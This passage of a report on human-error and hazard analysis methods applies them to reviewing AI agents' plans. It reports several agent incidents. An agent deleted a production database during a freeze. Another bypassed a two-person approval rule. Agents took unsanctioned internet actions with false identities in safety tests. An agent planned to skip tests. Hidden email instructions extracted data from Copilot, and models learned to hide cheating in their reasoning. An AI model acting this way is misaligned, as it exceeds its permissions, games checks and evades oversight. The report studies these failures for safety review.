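The flight-deck study is a harder test because the task is more complex and the analysts had no background in aviation or human factors. Harris and colleagues trained eight graduate engineers in SHERPA and gave them an HTA of an automatic approach and landing, a demonstration on a flight simulator, and photographs of the controls. The engineers predicted the pilots' errors twice, four weeks apart.

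Separately, 46 pilots from three British airlines answered a questionnaire about errors they or a colleague had made during such landings. They reported 57 types of error. The most common was turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob, which 78% of the pilots had done themselves. SHERPA's category "right action on the wrong object" covers this kind of error. About one in five pilots had forgotten to lower the landing gear until somebody reminded them.

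The table below shows three of the individual results and the combined result for all the analysts. The rates and the pooled index are calculated from the published counts.

| Analyst | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1, first attempt | 71 | 32 | 66 | 203 | 69% | 25% | 0.72 |
| Analyst 3, second attempt | 44 | 60 | 27 | 242 | 42% | 10% | 0.66 |
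| Analyst 4, second attempt | 98 | 6 | 116 | 153 | 94% | 43% | 0.76 |
| All analysts pooled | 52 | 5 | 4 | 179 | 91% | 2% | 0.95 |

The mean index was 0.68 on the first attempt and 0.71 on the second. (The paper's text gives a mean of about 0.6, which is lower than the figures in its table.) On both attempts, slightly more than half of the predictions matched errors that pilots had reported. On average, the analysts had more hits on the second attempt but also more false alarms.

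Harris and colleagues consider extra false alarms acceptable in a safety-critical industry if they come with more hits. The index doesn't reflect this preference because it weights the hit rate and the false alarm rate equally. Analyst 4 missed six errors and analyst 3 missed 60, yet their scores differ by only 0.10. Whether analyst 4's list is more useful depends on the reader, since a team certifying an aircraft can work through 116 false alarms but a person with a minute to approve an agent's plan can't.

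### Does pooling analysts help?

Harris and colleagues pool the analysts' predictions, counting an error as predicted if at least one analyst predicted it. This raises the index from about 0.7 to 0.95, which looks like a strong argument for using several analysts.

But pooling in this way can't remove false alarms, because an error that one analyst wrongly predicts stays in the pool. Analyst 4 raised 116 false alarms on the second attempt, and every analyst raised at least 27 on each attempt, so the pooled figure of only four must come from a different count. There are also 57 real errors in the pooled result, but about 104 in nearly all the individual ones. The pooled figures probably use a shorter list with broader categories. More analysts should still find more errors, but the jump to 0.95 doesn't measure how many more.

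In a 2009 study by Stanton and others, 37 students predicted errors in a landing task using SHERPA, Human Error HAZOP, HEIST (the method with tables of questions) and HET (the flight-deck checklist). The students using HET made the most accurate predictions. Pooling the predictions of several analysts and methods outperformed SHERPA, Human Error HAZOP or HEIST alone, but not HET.

The paper recommends a toolkit of several methods and several analysts. Its results seem to support the simpler approach of using a checklist made for the domain if a good one exists, and pooling predictions otherwise. HET was also quick to apply in the timing study mentioned earlier.

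HET's lead warrants caution, however, because a landing task was likely to suit a method whose error modes came partly from pilots' reports of landing errors. Similarly, someone could reasonably build a checklist for AI agents from logs of past failures, but would have to test it on failures not used to design it.

### Agreement between analysts and over time

Inter-analyst reliability is agreement between different analysts, and intra-analyst reliability is one analyst's agreement with their own earlier work. (Stanton and Baber's paper swaps the two names.) The two kinds of reliability can differ a lot. For example, an analyst who always overlooks errors in checking will produce consistent lists that a colleague would dispute.

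The studies mostly measure consistency over time, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. Stanton and Baber found values of 0.4 to 0.6 for students analysing the vending machine. They suggest inexperience may explain these values, since the earlier ticket-machine study reported much higher ones for experts. Harris and colleagues found about 0.7 for the engineers, which they call moderate. Even so, analyst 4 predicted 138 errors on the first attempt and 214 four weeks later, using the same method on the same task.

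The flight-deck results also show how much analysts differ. On the second attempt, the weakest of the eight analysts predicted 42% of the errors that pilots had reported and the strongest predicted 94%, although all had the same training and materials. A company that hires one newly trained analyst could get either result and would have no easy way of knowing which.

Agreement alone would not settle the matter, because analysts can agree and still be wrong, as the Bayer team was about the interlock.

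### How far do these results carry?

Most of the analysts were students or newly trained engineers, and all the students had used the vending machine. Experienced analysts might do better on the same tasks, but they might also do worse on an unfamiliar plant or a plan that nobody has carried out before. Buying chocolate, with nine types of error, is also much easier to analyse fully than starting up a refinery unit.

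A more serious problem is that some false alarms are real errors that nobody has seen yet. Stanton and Baber defend their sample of 75 purchases with the ticket-machine study, in which 90% of the types of error appeared within the first 20 purchases and no new types appeared after 75. This is reassuring for common errors, but an error that one buyer in 100 makes has a 47% chance of not appearing in 75 purchases, and for an error that one buyer in 1,000 makes, the chance is 93%. An analyst who correctly predicts such an error will probably lose points for it. The index is therefore least reliable for rare errors with severe consequences, which hazard studies exist largely to find.

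The pilot questionnaire reduces this problem because it covers whole careers instead of a single landing. However, Harris and colleagues derived many of its questions from the same HTA that the analysts used. If the HTA left out something pilots do, the analysts were unlikely to predict an error there, and the questionnaire was unlikely to cover it. Pilots could add other errors in a comments section, but people remember less without prompts. The predictions and reports may therefore agree partly because both drew on the same HTA.

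Another limitation of the evidence is that Neville Stanton took part in all the studies described above. He and Baber developed TAFEI and also tested it, in the vending-machine study and in *Validating task analysis for error identification* (Stanton and Baber, 2005). The results may still be right, and some are unflattering to the methods, but tests by people with no stake in a method would be more convincing. Erik Hollnagel and two colleagues reported a 68.6% match between predicted and actual outcomes for a rival method, CREAM, which Hollnagel developed. In *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods*, Stanton (2016) notes that books on such methods had changed very little in how they report reliability and validity, and calls for more studies.

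A structured method probably helps a novice find more errors than unaided judgement does. It is much less clear how much it helps an experienced team with a hazardous procedure.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in a hazard worksheet for about a cent, so cost is no longer a reason to skip a study. But how good the entries appear to be depends heavily on how researchers measure their quality.

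Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same process plant diagram and prompt, then compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% on F1, a measure of overlap with the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid. The worksheets evidently looked right, so a reviewer who judged them by appearance would be misled. The models also relied too much on procedural safeguards, which leave the operator to prevent the accident.

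The study used older models, such as GPT-4o, and covered equipment rather than a procedure. Newer models may well do better, but a high similarity score would not be evidence that they do.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for GPT-4o with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled. For an aircraft's braking system, the model proposed 50 unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context. Reviewers judged 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. Two earlier studies cited in the paper had found about half or fewer of such outputs correct.

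Part of the difference may come from giving the model a diagram of the whole system and a list of its hazards. But the aircraft braking system is a worked example in the STPA handbook, and the model may have seen it in training, as the paper acknowledges. The reviewers also appear to have been lenient. In the same experiment, they judged 49 of 50 accident scenarios correct and useful, although 22 of these concerned hazards from other examples in the handbook, such as a satellite failing to collect scientific data. Reviewers accepted 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions that the model suggested, but nobody counted the ones it missed, so the proportion it found is unknown.

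*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test. It uses 3,000 cases from car manufacturers' hazard analyses, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe the hazard in each driving situation and rate the risk. They were very good at naming the people at risk, scoring up to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, but none scored above 0.20 on the chain of events leading to the hazard. In one case, the expert described the car going downhill towards a vehicle 33 metres ahead. A model correctly predicted a rear-end collision, but put the car on a straight road and left out the slope and the distance.

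The models rated risk poorly. Their best F1 score, averaged over the risk classes, was 0.261. A simple set of rules based on speeds, road types and a few other facts scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of cases they wrongly put in the lowest risk class from 14.9% to 41.0%. This mistake is dangerous because the standard requires no special safety measures for that class.

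Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a third settled their differences. The engineers were checking existing answers, while the models had to produce their own, so comparing the two is not quite fair. Still, the engineers' agreement suggests that the models' low scores don't merely reflect disagreement among experts.

In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), experts on a portable water system reviewed a model's HAZOP for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Judging coverage takes someone who knows the system, because a reader who sees only the worksheet can reject a bad entry but can't easily notice a missing one.

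### Letting software create every slot

One way to reduce omissions is to have ordinary software, not the model, list the combinations to consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model first proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure, which consists of the controllers and the commands they give. Software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot with a specific unsafe control action or explain why none applies. For every unsafe control action, the software creates another slot for a rule to prevent it. Finally, automatic checks flag problems such as vague wording and unverified references to standards.

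This ensures that every combination has an entry when a model does the review, as full recording does for a human team. Software also avoids the fatigue that can affect a human team by the second week.

However, the software creates no slot in the grid for a command that the model leaves out of the control structure. Five models analysed the same three systems (automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing), and their average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 to 183. The software also recorded eight incomplete answers from one model as "not applicable". The log records what happened, but a person who reads only the worksheet could mistake a technical failure for a judgement that there is no hazard.

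The models were more consistent with themselves than with one another. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the analyses for four of the models, each model's count of unsafe control actions usually varied by 12% or less, compared with a fourfold difference between models. Similar counts don't prove that the contents were the same, and agreement on content is hard to measure. An early version of the system matched entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Comparing the entries' wording found some matches, and comparing their meanings found many more.

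Tetteh and colleagues had no human experts score the analyses, so they showed that the software fills the grid but not whether the entries are right. A written plan makes the rows easier to create because it already lists the steps. For the seven-step database move, software could apply seven guide words to every step and create 49 slots without using a model to decide what to include, but it would have no row for a step missing from the plan. If only a third of the entries were valid, roughly the best rate in Lee and colleagues' study, the approver would have to find about 16 real concerns among 33 invalid ones.

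## Should a reviewer classify what went wrong or why it went wrong?

A predicted error such as "the agent skips the comparison" describes only what an observer would see. The agent may have lost the instruction, thought it had already made the comparison, or decided to save time. In 1993 Erik Hollnagel called the observable form of an erroneous action its phenotype and the cause its genotype. Most HAZOP guide words and SHERPA error modes describe phenotypes, so a team can use them without a theory of how the mind works.

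### What a log can show

Hollnagel started from nine simple phenotypes, each of which an observer can detect by comparing a single action with a plan. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) lists them. The examples below use the seven-step plan for moving a database.

| Simple phenotype | Example |
|---|---|
| Premature start | The agent starts the comparison while the copying is still running |
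| Delayed start | The agent stops writes an hour later than agreed |
| Premature finish | The agent compares one table out of ten and stops |
| Delayed completion | The copying runs past its time limit |
| Omission | The agent never compares the copy with the original |
| Jump forward | After copying, the agent goes straight to switching the application over |
| Jump backward | After resuming writes, the agent copies the old data again |
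| Repetition | The agent sends the same command twice in a row |
| Intrusion | The agent changes a firewall setting that the plan does not mention |

Complex phenotypes are combinations of these. If the agent copies the data, switches the application over and only then makes the comparison, it has jumped forward over step 4 and then back to it. Hollnagel calls this a reversal. In a capture, several intrusions form part of some other task, as when the agent carries on with the steps of a routine software update. In place losing, the agent skips and jumps until the order is arbitrary. Hollnagel's list also includes recovery, in which someone goes back to do actions they had left out, so a phenotype is a departure from the plan that may or may not do harm.

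Software can find many of these departures by comparing the log with the plan, but it may find them too late. When the agent goes from step 3 to step 5, the log looks the same whether the agent will do step 4 a minute later or never. If a monitor waits until it can classify the departure as a reversal or an omission, the application will already have switched to the new server. It is safer to stop the agent as soon as it jumps ahead.

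The simple phenotypes concern order and timing, and none covers performing the right action on the wrong object. If the agent deletes the live database instead of the old one, a reviewer would have to record an omission (the planned deletion) and an intrusion (the actual one). The reviewer could see this only if the log recorded which database each command affected.

### Theories of why people err

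The best-known causal schemes come from psychology. In 1981 Donald Norman explained slips, actions that people do not carry out as intended. In his model, people act through learned patterns, called schemas, that a situation triggers. A slip can occur when an unrelated schema becomes active or when the right one fades before anything triggers it.

Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control their actions. James Reason used these levels in 1990 to separate slips and lapses from mistakes. In a slip or lapse, the plan is right but the person doesn't carry it out correctly, because of a failure of action or memory. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. The table applies the scheme to a human administrator who skips the comparison.

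| Rasmussen's level | How the person acts | Type of error | Why the administrator skips the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Follows a practised pattern with little conscious control | Slip or lapse | A phone call interrupts her, and she resumes at the wrong step |
| Rule | Recognises a situation and applies a stored rule | Mistake: a bad rule, or a good one in the wrong place | She applies a rule for small databases to a large one |
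| Knowledge | Works out what to do in an unfamiliar situation | Mistake: incomplete or inaccurate understanding | She believes that the copying tool checks the contents itself |

Reason added violations, which are intentional. An administrator commits a violation if she knows that the plan requires the comparison but skips it to finish on time. The log would be the same in all four cases.

Reason's scheme doesn't classify errors only by cause. He lists omission, repetition and reversal, which are phenotypes, among the slips that come from checking one's progress at the wrong moment. Bolton finds the boundaries between Reason's types of slip fuzzy. He proposes classifying an error by where the person departs from a formal model of the task and what information they failed to attend to. This links each observable departure to a possible cause. But Bolton assumes that the person knows how to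 do the task, so his scheme is less useful when the person misunderstood the plan or chose not to follow it.

### Does the cause point to the remedy?

The classic argument for looking at causes comes from the Boeing B-17 bomber, which had an unusually high number of crash landings in the Second World War. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied its controls. Pilots were retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The phenotype, right action on the wrong object, might suggest only that pilots should take more care. Chapanis found that the two switches were identical, sat next to each other and were used one after the other. He attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear control and a wedge to the flap control.

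The psychological category would not have been enough either. Calling the error a slip means that the pilot's intention was right, but it doesn't suggest the remedy, a rubber wheel. Chapanis found that by looking at the cockpit. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, blaming the pilot, the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently, had seemed obvious. Research by Paul Fitts and a colleague then linked such errors to the design of displays and controls, and found that they were most common when the work was demanding.

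This is the core of the objection to treating "human error" as a cause. The US road safety agency assigns 94% of crashes to the driver, and people often repeat this as "94% of serious accidents are caused by human error". Such a figure identifies the last person involved but gives no reason to examine the road, the car or the driver's working hours. Read and colleagues argue that accidents come from interactions across a whole system and can happen even when everybody behaves normally. They cite Rasmussen's 1997 model, in which pressure to be efficient and save effort gradually moves normal behaviour towards the limit of what is safe. The Texas City operators overfilled the tower in most startups for what seemed to them a good reason, and this behaviour fits Rasmussen's model better than it fits any kind of slip.

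The objection is right about where to look for remedies, but step-by-step categories are still useful. A reviewer with an afternoon to check a plan can't redesign the company, but still needs to know which step could go wrong. Read and colleagues accept that the study of human error has made a useful contribution. The criticism also applies less to phenotypes than to genotypes, because "the operator opened the valve before step 3" blames nobody and makes no claim about the operator's mind. Hollnagel had questioned whether human error exists as a phenomenon at all in 1983, ten years before he published his phenotypes.

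### How researchers classify the failures of AI agents

Taxonomies of agent failure usually mix what happened with why it happened. MAST, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, covers systems in which several language-model agents work together. They derived its categories from execution traces (records of what the agents wrote and did) and concentrated on reasoning and coordination. A reviewer can read the messages agents send to coordinate, but usually has to infer a fault in their reasoning.

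*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) added failures of planning and of the surrounding software. Four annotators with debugging experience labelled 841 errors in 148 traces from agents that fixed software or searched for information. About 42% were badly formatted output or failures to follow instructions, which a reviewer can often see by comparing the output with the request.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) sorts ten failure modes into reasoning, control flow and action, according to where a failure appears in the trace. The scheme is based on failed runs and earlier taxonomies, including MAST. Several of the reasoning modes, such as overlooking relevant information from earlier in the run, are claims about why the agent went wrong, even though sorting failures by where they appear sounds like a classification of phenotypes.

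In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs and grouped the failures into six modes. They object to labels such as "incorrect information retrieval" because the same label could mean that the agent misread a tool's response, never fetched a piece of data or misunderstood the task, and each of these needs a different fix.

| Taxonomy | Mainly what happened | Mainly why |
|---|---|---|
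| Deshpande and colleagues | Badly formatted output; repeated tool calls; timeouts | Misinterpreting a tool's output; misunderstanding the task |
| Bi and colleagues | Repeating steps in a loop; stopping too early; a tool call that fails | Missing information in the model's input; overlooking earlier information |
| Song and colleagues | Running out of turns or tokens; breaking a rule of the domain | A wrong idea of the current state of the environment |

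The same event can also get different labels. In one of the TRAIL traces, the agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen. The annotators labelled this a tool selection error. Under Bi and colleagues' definitions, it would be an action mismatch, an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning. In a person this would look like a slip, since the stated intention was right and the action was wrong. A reviewer can call it an action mismatch without claiming that the agent was inattentive.

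Taxonomies also differ in which step they count as the failure. Suppose the agent stops writes too late at step 2, so the copy lacks some records, and then skips the comparison at step 4 that would have revealed this. Song and colleagues look for the first subtask that failed and never recovered, which would be step 2. Bi and colleagues look for the failure that best explains the bad outcome, and could reasonably choose step 4.

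*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts instead from the methods of accident investigation and proposes three kinds of factor. System factors include training data and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and any malicious text that the agent reads. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. The paper defines these errors as observable flaws in what the agent does and does not assume that it has human-like cognition, so an "understanding failure" is a hypothesis for an investigator to test. This is a sensible way to borrow from Reason and Norman, because it keeps the useful questions without assuming that an agent fails for human reasons such as fatigue.

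The systems objection applies to agents as well. Song and colleagues kept the same agents and models and changed only the environment, for example by telling the agent explicitly when its state had changed and by moving routine calculations into the tools. Success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5% on average. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 modes and finds every mode at both low and high levels of autonomy. What people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on the agent's setup. In one incident, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A reviewer could accurately write that the agent broke a rule, but noting that it had an engineer's access would show the company what to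 change.

### Do annotators agree on causes?

The published figures provide little evidence on this. Deshpande and colleagues measured agreement on a separate set of 63 traces and describe it as high, but their categories mix phenotypes with causes. Wang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That figure measures only agreement on whether each of 50 candidate incidents belonged in the study, which is an easier question than why the agent failed.

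Annotators may also agree on a cause only because they have all read the agent's written reasoning in the trace and believed it. Bi and colleagues avoid part of this problem in one of their test sets by inserting faults into successful runs, so they know each failure's type and location. Their diagnostic system correctly located between 28% and 54% of these failures, depending on the model. The best model was GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Inserted faults may also be easier or harder to recognise than natural ones.

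### One skipped check, three explanations

Suppose the log of the database move shows step 3 followed by step 5. The agent copied the data and switched the application over without comparing the copy with the original. The phenotype is certain, but it has at least three possible causes.

| Explanation | What may have happened | Evidence to look for | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The software around the model shortened the history and dropped step 4 | The complete text that the model received before step 5 | Include the remaining steps in every input |
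| Misreading | The copying tool reported "verified" after counting the records, and the agent took this as the comparison | The tool's message and what the agent wrote about it | Make the tool say what it checked |
| Deliberate shortcut | The comparison would have broken the one-hour limit on stopping writes | The time left, and any reasoning that mentions it | Allow more time, or have the agent ask a person |

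A repair aimed at the wrong cause will not fix the problem. For example, reminding the agent about step 4 will not help if the cause was a lack of time, and extending the time limit will not help if the instruction never reached the model.

One response that needs no diagnosis is to have software outside the agent's control refuse to switch the application over until it has received a comparison showing that the data match. For a step that can do serious harm, it makes sense to install such a barrier immediately and investigate afterwards. But the cause still affects how long the barrier stays effective. At the Bayer plant, operators bypassed an interlock because the heater could not meet the interlock's condition. Similarly, an agent with too little time for the full comparison may look for a way around the barrier or compare only part of the data.

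Investigators can rerun an incident involving an agent, which they can't do with a person. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the model version, its settings and complete records of its inputs and outputs to make this possible. An investigator could restore the missing instruction, reword the tool's message or remove the time limit, changing one thing at a time. If the agent skipped the comparison in 15 of 20 runs with the time limit and in one of 20 without it, the limit would be a likely cause. A single rerun would prove little, since an agent can act differently each time. The inputs and outputs may also no longer be available. Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default in 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, so a company that discovers missing records after two months needs its own logs.

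### How far to trust the agent's own reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This looks like direct evidence of the cause, and sometimes it is very useful. In one evaluation that Ezell and colleagues describe, an OpenAI agent's reasoning included an explicit plan to cheat by skipping software tests. Without that text, an investigator could have mistaken a deliberate shortcut for an oversight.

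But Ezell and colleagues also cite 2023 research which found that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its answer, and a 2025 finding that models penalised for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide the undesirable behaviour. Reasoning is therefore stronger evidence when it reveals a shortcut than when it doesn't mention one. If the agent wrote "no time to compare, moving on" before step 5, a shortcut is the leading explanation. All three explanations remain open if it wrote nothing about the comparison.

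The agent's later explanation deserves still less weight. When an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database in July 2025, it reported, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". That sentence clearly states the phenotype, which the logs could confirm. Logs alone can't confirm a cause that an agent offers afterwards, which may be only a plausible story that fits the record. People have a similar difficulty. Read and colleagues note that the pilots in the wartime research were often as puzzled by their errors as the psychologists were.

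Even a full record of a model's reasoning may not settle the cause. In the EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential information. Ezell and colleagues say that Copilot may have failed to tell the instructions from a genuine request, or may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To help decide between these explanations, they would want the model's reasoning, the activity logs and the documentation of Microsoft's defences.

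The studies of unfaithful and hidden reasoning used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how faithful the reasoning of late-2026 models is. We can't infer it from greater ability either, because a more capable model could explain itself better or conceal more. For now, a reviewer can reasonably use an agent's reasoning to choose which explanation to test first, and use its inputs, the tools' outputs and repeated runs to confirm it. The record of the skipped check should give the phenotype as a fact and each cause as a hypothesis, with the evidence for it.

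## How can a review find actions that nobody planned?

An extraneous action, such as the changed firewall setting that Hollnagel would call an intrusion, has no step in the plan. It appears in the log afterwards, but a reviewer who checks the plan step by step beforehand has no entry that prompts them to consider it.

### Counting the departures

There are seven ways to omit one step from a seven-step plan, such as the one for moving the customer database. The table compares this with the number of other ways an agent with 50 tools could depart from the plan. It counts extra calls to the same tool as one departure, regardless of what they act on.

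| Departure from the plan | Number | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| One step left out | 7 | One for each step |
| Any combination of steps left out | 127 | 2⁷ − 1 |
| Every step done once, in a wrong order | 5,039 | 7! − 1 |
| One extra tool call | 400 | 8 places × 50 tools |
| Two extra tool calls | 90,000 | 36 pairs of places × 50² |
| Three extra tool calls | 15 million | 120 sets of places × 50³ |

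Each of the 5,039 wrong orders of a seven-step plan reverses at least one pair of neighbouring steps, so six rules of the form "do step 4 only after step 3" exclude them all. To find out which reversals are dangerous, a reviewer has to consider 21 pairs of steps. The reviewer can list both the rules and the pairs from the plan alone.

Omissions form a closed list, and so do wrong orders, even though a wrong order is an error of commission. Extraneous actions are open-ended because the planned sequence doesn't list the extra tool calls, and 400 single insertions is only a starting count. If one tool deletes files and the server holds 10,000 of them, that tool alone accounts for 80,000 single insertions. If the agent has a command line, it can write a script of any length, so the number has no useful bound.

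Software can do some of the searching. Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass have worked with programs that take a formal model of a task and add erroneous acts to it, up to a set number. A model checker then explores every state that the model can reach and reports any that are harmful.

Checking states can take much less work than checking sequences, because many sequences leave the system in the same condition. The eight-state model of the database move tracks the server in use, whether writes are on and whether the copy is complete. If each of the 50 tools had one fixed effect, the checker would have at most 8 × 50 = 400 combinations of state and tool to examine, however many extra calls the agent made. Each further two-valued fact doubles the number of states, so 20 facts give about a million. As with the kettle matrix that had no "overfilled" state, the check will miss any harm that the model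 leaves out, such as an agent emailing customer records to an outsider.

### Errors of commission at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty with reactor operators. A probabilistic safety assessment estimates how likely combinations of equipment failure and human error are to cause a serious accident, and human reliability analysis supplies the estimates for human error. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote a widely used handbook for this analysis. In the draft that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released in 1980, they gave the "extraneous act" its own category. People perform such acts all the time, for example by smoking a cigarette or scratching their nose. Swain and Guttmann counted an act as an error only if it could degrade the system, so an analyst has to know its possible effects before classifying it.

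The final version, Sandia National Lab's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in 1983. *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) summarises the handbook's errors of commission as errors of selection, order, timing and amount, all of which concern a task the operator was supposed to do. The handbook's method gives a probability for picking the wrong switch from a row, but analysts typically did not model what operating that switch would do to the plant.

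Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, explain how extraneous actions came to be left out of analyses. A nuclear analyst usually starts from a piece of equipment whose failure would matter and asks whether operators control it. If they do, the analyst looks through the operating procedures for steps that could go wrong. This works well for omissions, but thinking of every path the procedures don't cover is much harder. Boring and Joe conclude that starting from a task analysis gives a better chance of finding commissions. That is probably true for wrong decisions within a task, but a task analysis also lists only intended steps, so it leaves out extraneous actions too. The usual method seems to miss these actions because the analyst goes back to the procedures, rather than because the analyst starts from equipment.

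Later methods narrowed the search in different ways. *A Procedure for the Analysis of Errors of Commission* (Julius, 1995) starts from the moments when operators have to intervene to make the reactor safe, and looks for the conditions under which an error is likely. ATHEANA, which the NRC published in 2000 in *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis*, starts from a scenario. The team describes how an accident would normally unfold and defines the unsafe actions. It then looks for gaps in what operators know and for variations on the scenario in which an unsafe action would seem right. In an international comparison that He and colleagues cite, ATHEANA's descriptions matched most of the harder events well. However, its probabilities rest on expert judgement, and other experts might give very different ones.

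The Commission Errors Search and Assessment method (CESA) works in the opposite direction. In *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study*, Reer, Dang and Hirschberg (2004) listed the key actions that a Swiss plant's procedures require in an emergency, then searched for situations in which each action would be wrong. Stopping a pump, for instance, is correct in some emergencies but makes others worse. The researchers found plausible situations and made preliminary probability estimates for four of them.

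CESA keeps the list finite by considering only actions that some procedure requires. Reer and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only a subset of errors of commission. The idea would transfer fairly well to agents. A company could list what its agents routinely do in other jobs, such as restarting a service, clearing old files or widening an access permission, and ask when each action would be harmful during a database move. This method would still miss anything that no agent had done before.

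He and colleagues also review a proposal from the British operator EDF Energy to look for complex commissions only where a human operator has to make a decision. In the database plan, the obvious decision points are a failed restore and a failed comparison. But an agent may choose its next action after every tool call, so decision points narrow the search much less for an agent than for a human operator following a written procedure.

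None of these methods became universal. A 2017 survey of nuclear organisations covered errors of commission that make an accident worse after it has begun. Of the 17 organisations that answered this question, four modelled both the errors and their effects explicitly, seven included them only in their error probabilities, and six did not consider them. Mosneron-Dupin's earlier paper, *Human centered modeling in human reliability analysis*, had named extraneous actions as an area where progress was particularly necessary. It also warned that if nobody trusted human reliability analysis, designers would have to replace human actions with automatic ones, which are easier to assess. An AI agent's actions are also automatic, but they are not easier to assess than a person's.

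The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2000) identifies an important error of commission by its consequence, which is that some component, system or function becomes unavailable. A plant has a limited number of important components, so two Belgian organisations in the 2017 survey suggested going through the important equipment piece by piece and asking whether an error of commission could disable it.

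### What "as well as" and "other than" add

Two of the HAZOP guide words seem well suited to finding actions that nobody planned. One is "other than". Applying it to step 3 of the database plan, "copy the data", quickly produces specific deviations because the step limits the possibilities. The agent could copy the wrong database, or copy the right one to the wrong server.

The guide word "as well as" gives only the prompt "the agent copies the data and does something else", and the team has to work out what the something else could be. It might think of an agent that deletes old backups to make room, turns off logging to speed up the copying, or saves a password in a script. It might also think of nothing and move on. Going through all seven steps produces seven such prompts, but the number of possible extra actions is unlimited, and the team can't tell when it has finished.

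Unplanned actions are easier to find at a chemical plant, because the number of valves within reach is limited and the operators on the team know the usual shortcuts. Logs of an agent's similar jobs show only what agents have already done. The guide word "as well as" is more productive if the team adds an object to it. People can answer "What else could the agent do to the backups during this step?", but someone has to think of the backups first.

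### Evidence from 122 test runs

AI agents have already taken extraneous actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the abilities of advanced models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

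| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 9 out of 43 result is not a reliable failure rate of 21%. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents internet access. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that their actions were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) offers some corroboration, reporting that a second testing firm announced similar incidents on the same day.

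The agents did this to complete the task. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so better prompts alone would not have prevented this.

AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. A review team using the guide word "as well as" might well have written down beforehand that "the agent downloads tools and uses the connection for something else", but it would then have had to decide whether the row mattered. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had not anticipated that agents would use the connection to target people. Asking whom an agent could reach through the connection, and noticing that it could reach almost anyone,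 would have been enough, even if nobody foresaw the false identities.

Commission errors deserve close attention when an AI agent can send messages and delete data, because they change something before anyone can dismiss them as false alarms. For AI systems that only give advice, Radpour (2026) reasonably argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that commission errors are mostly false alarms, which waste some time, whereas the catastrophic failures are hazards that people silently overlook. If a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI system independently spots 70%, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. This could even be a reason to ask a model to suggest extraneous actions that a human reviewer has missed.

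### Harmful actions that help

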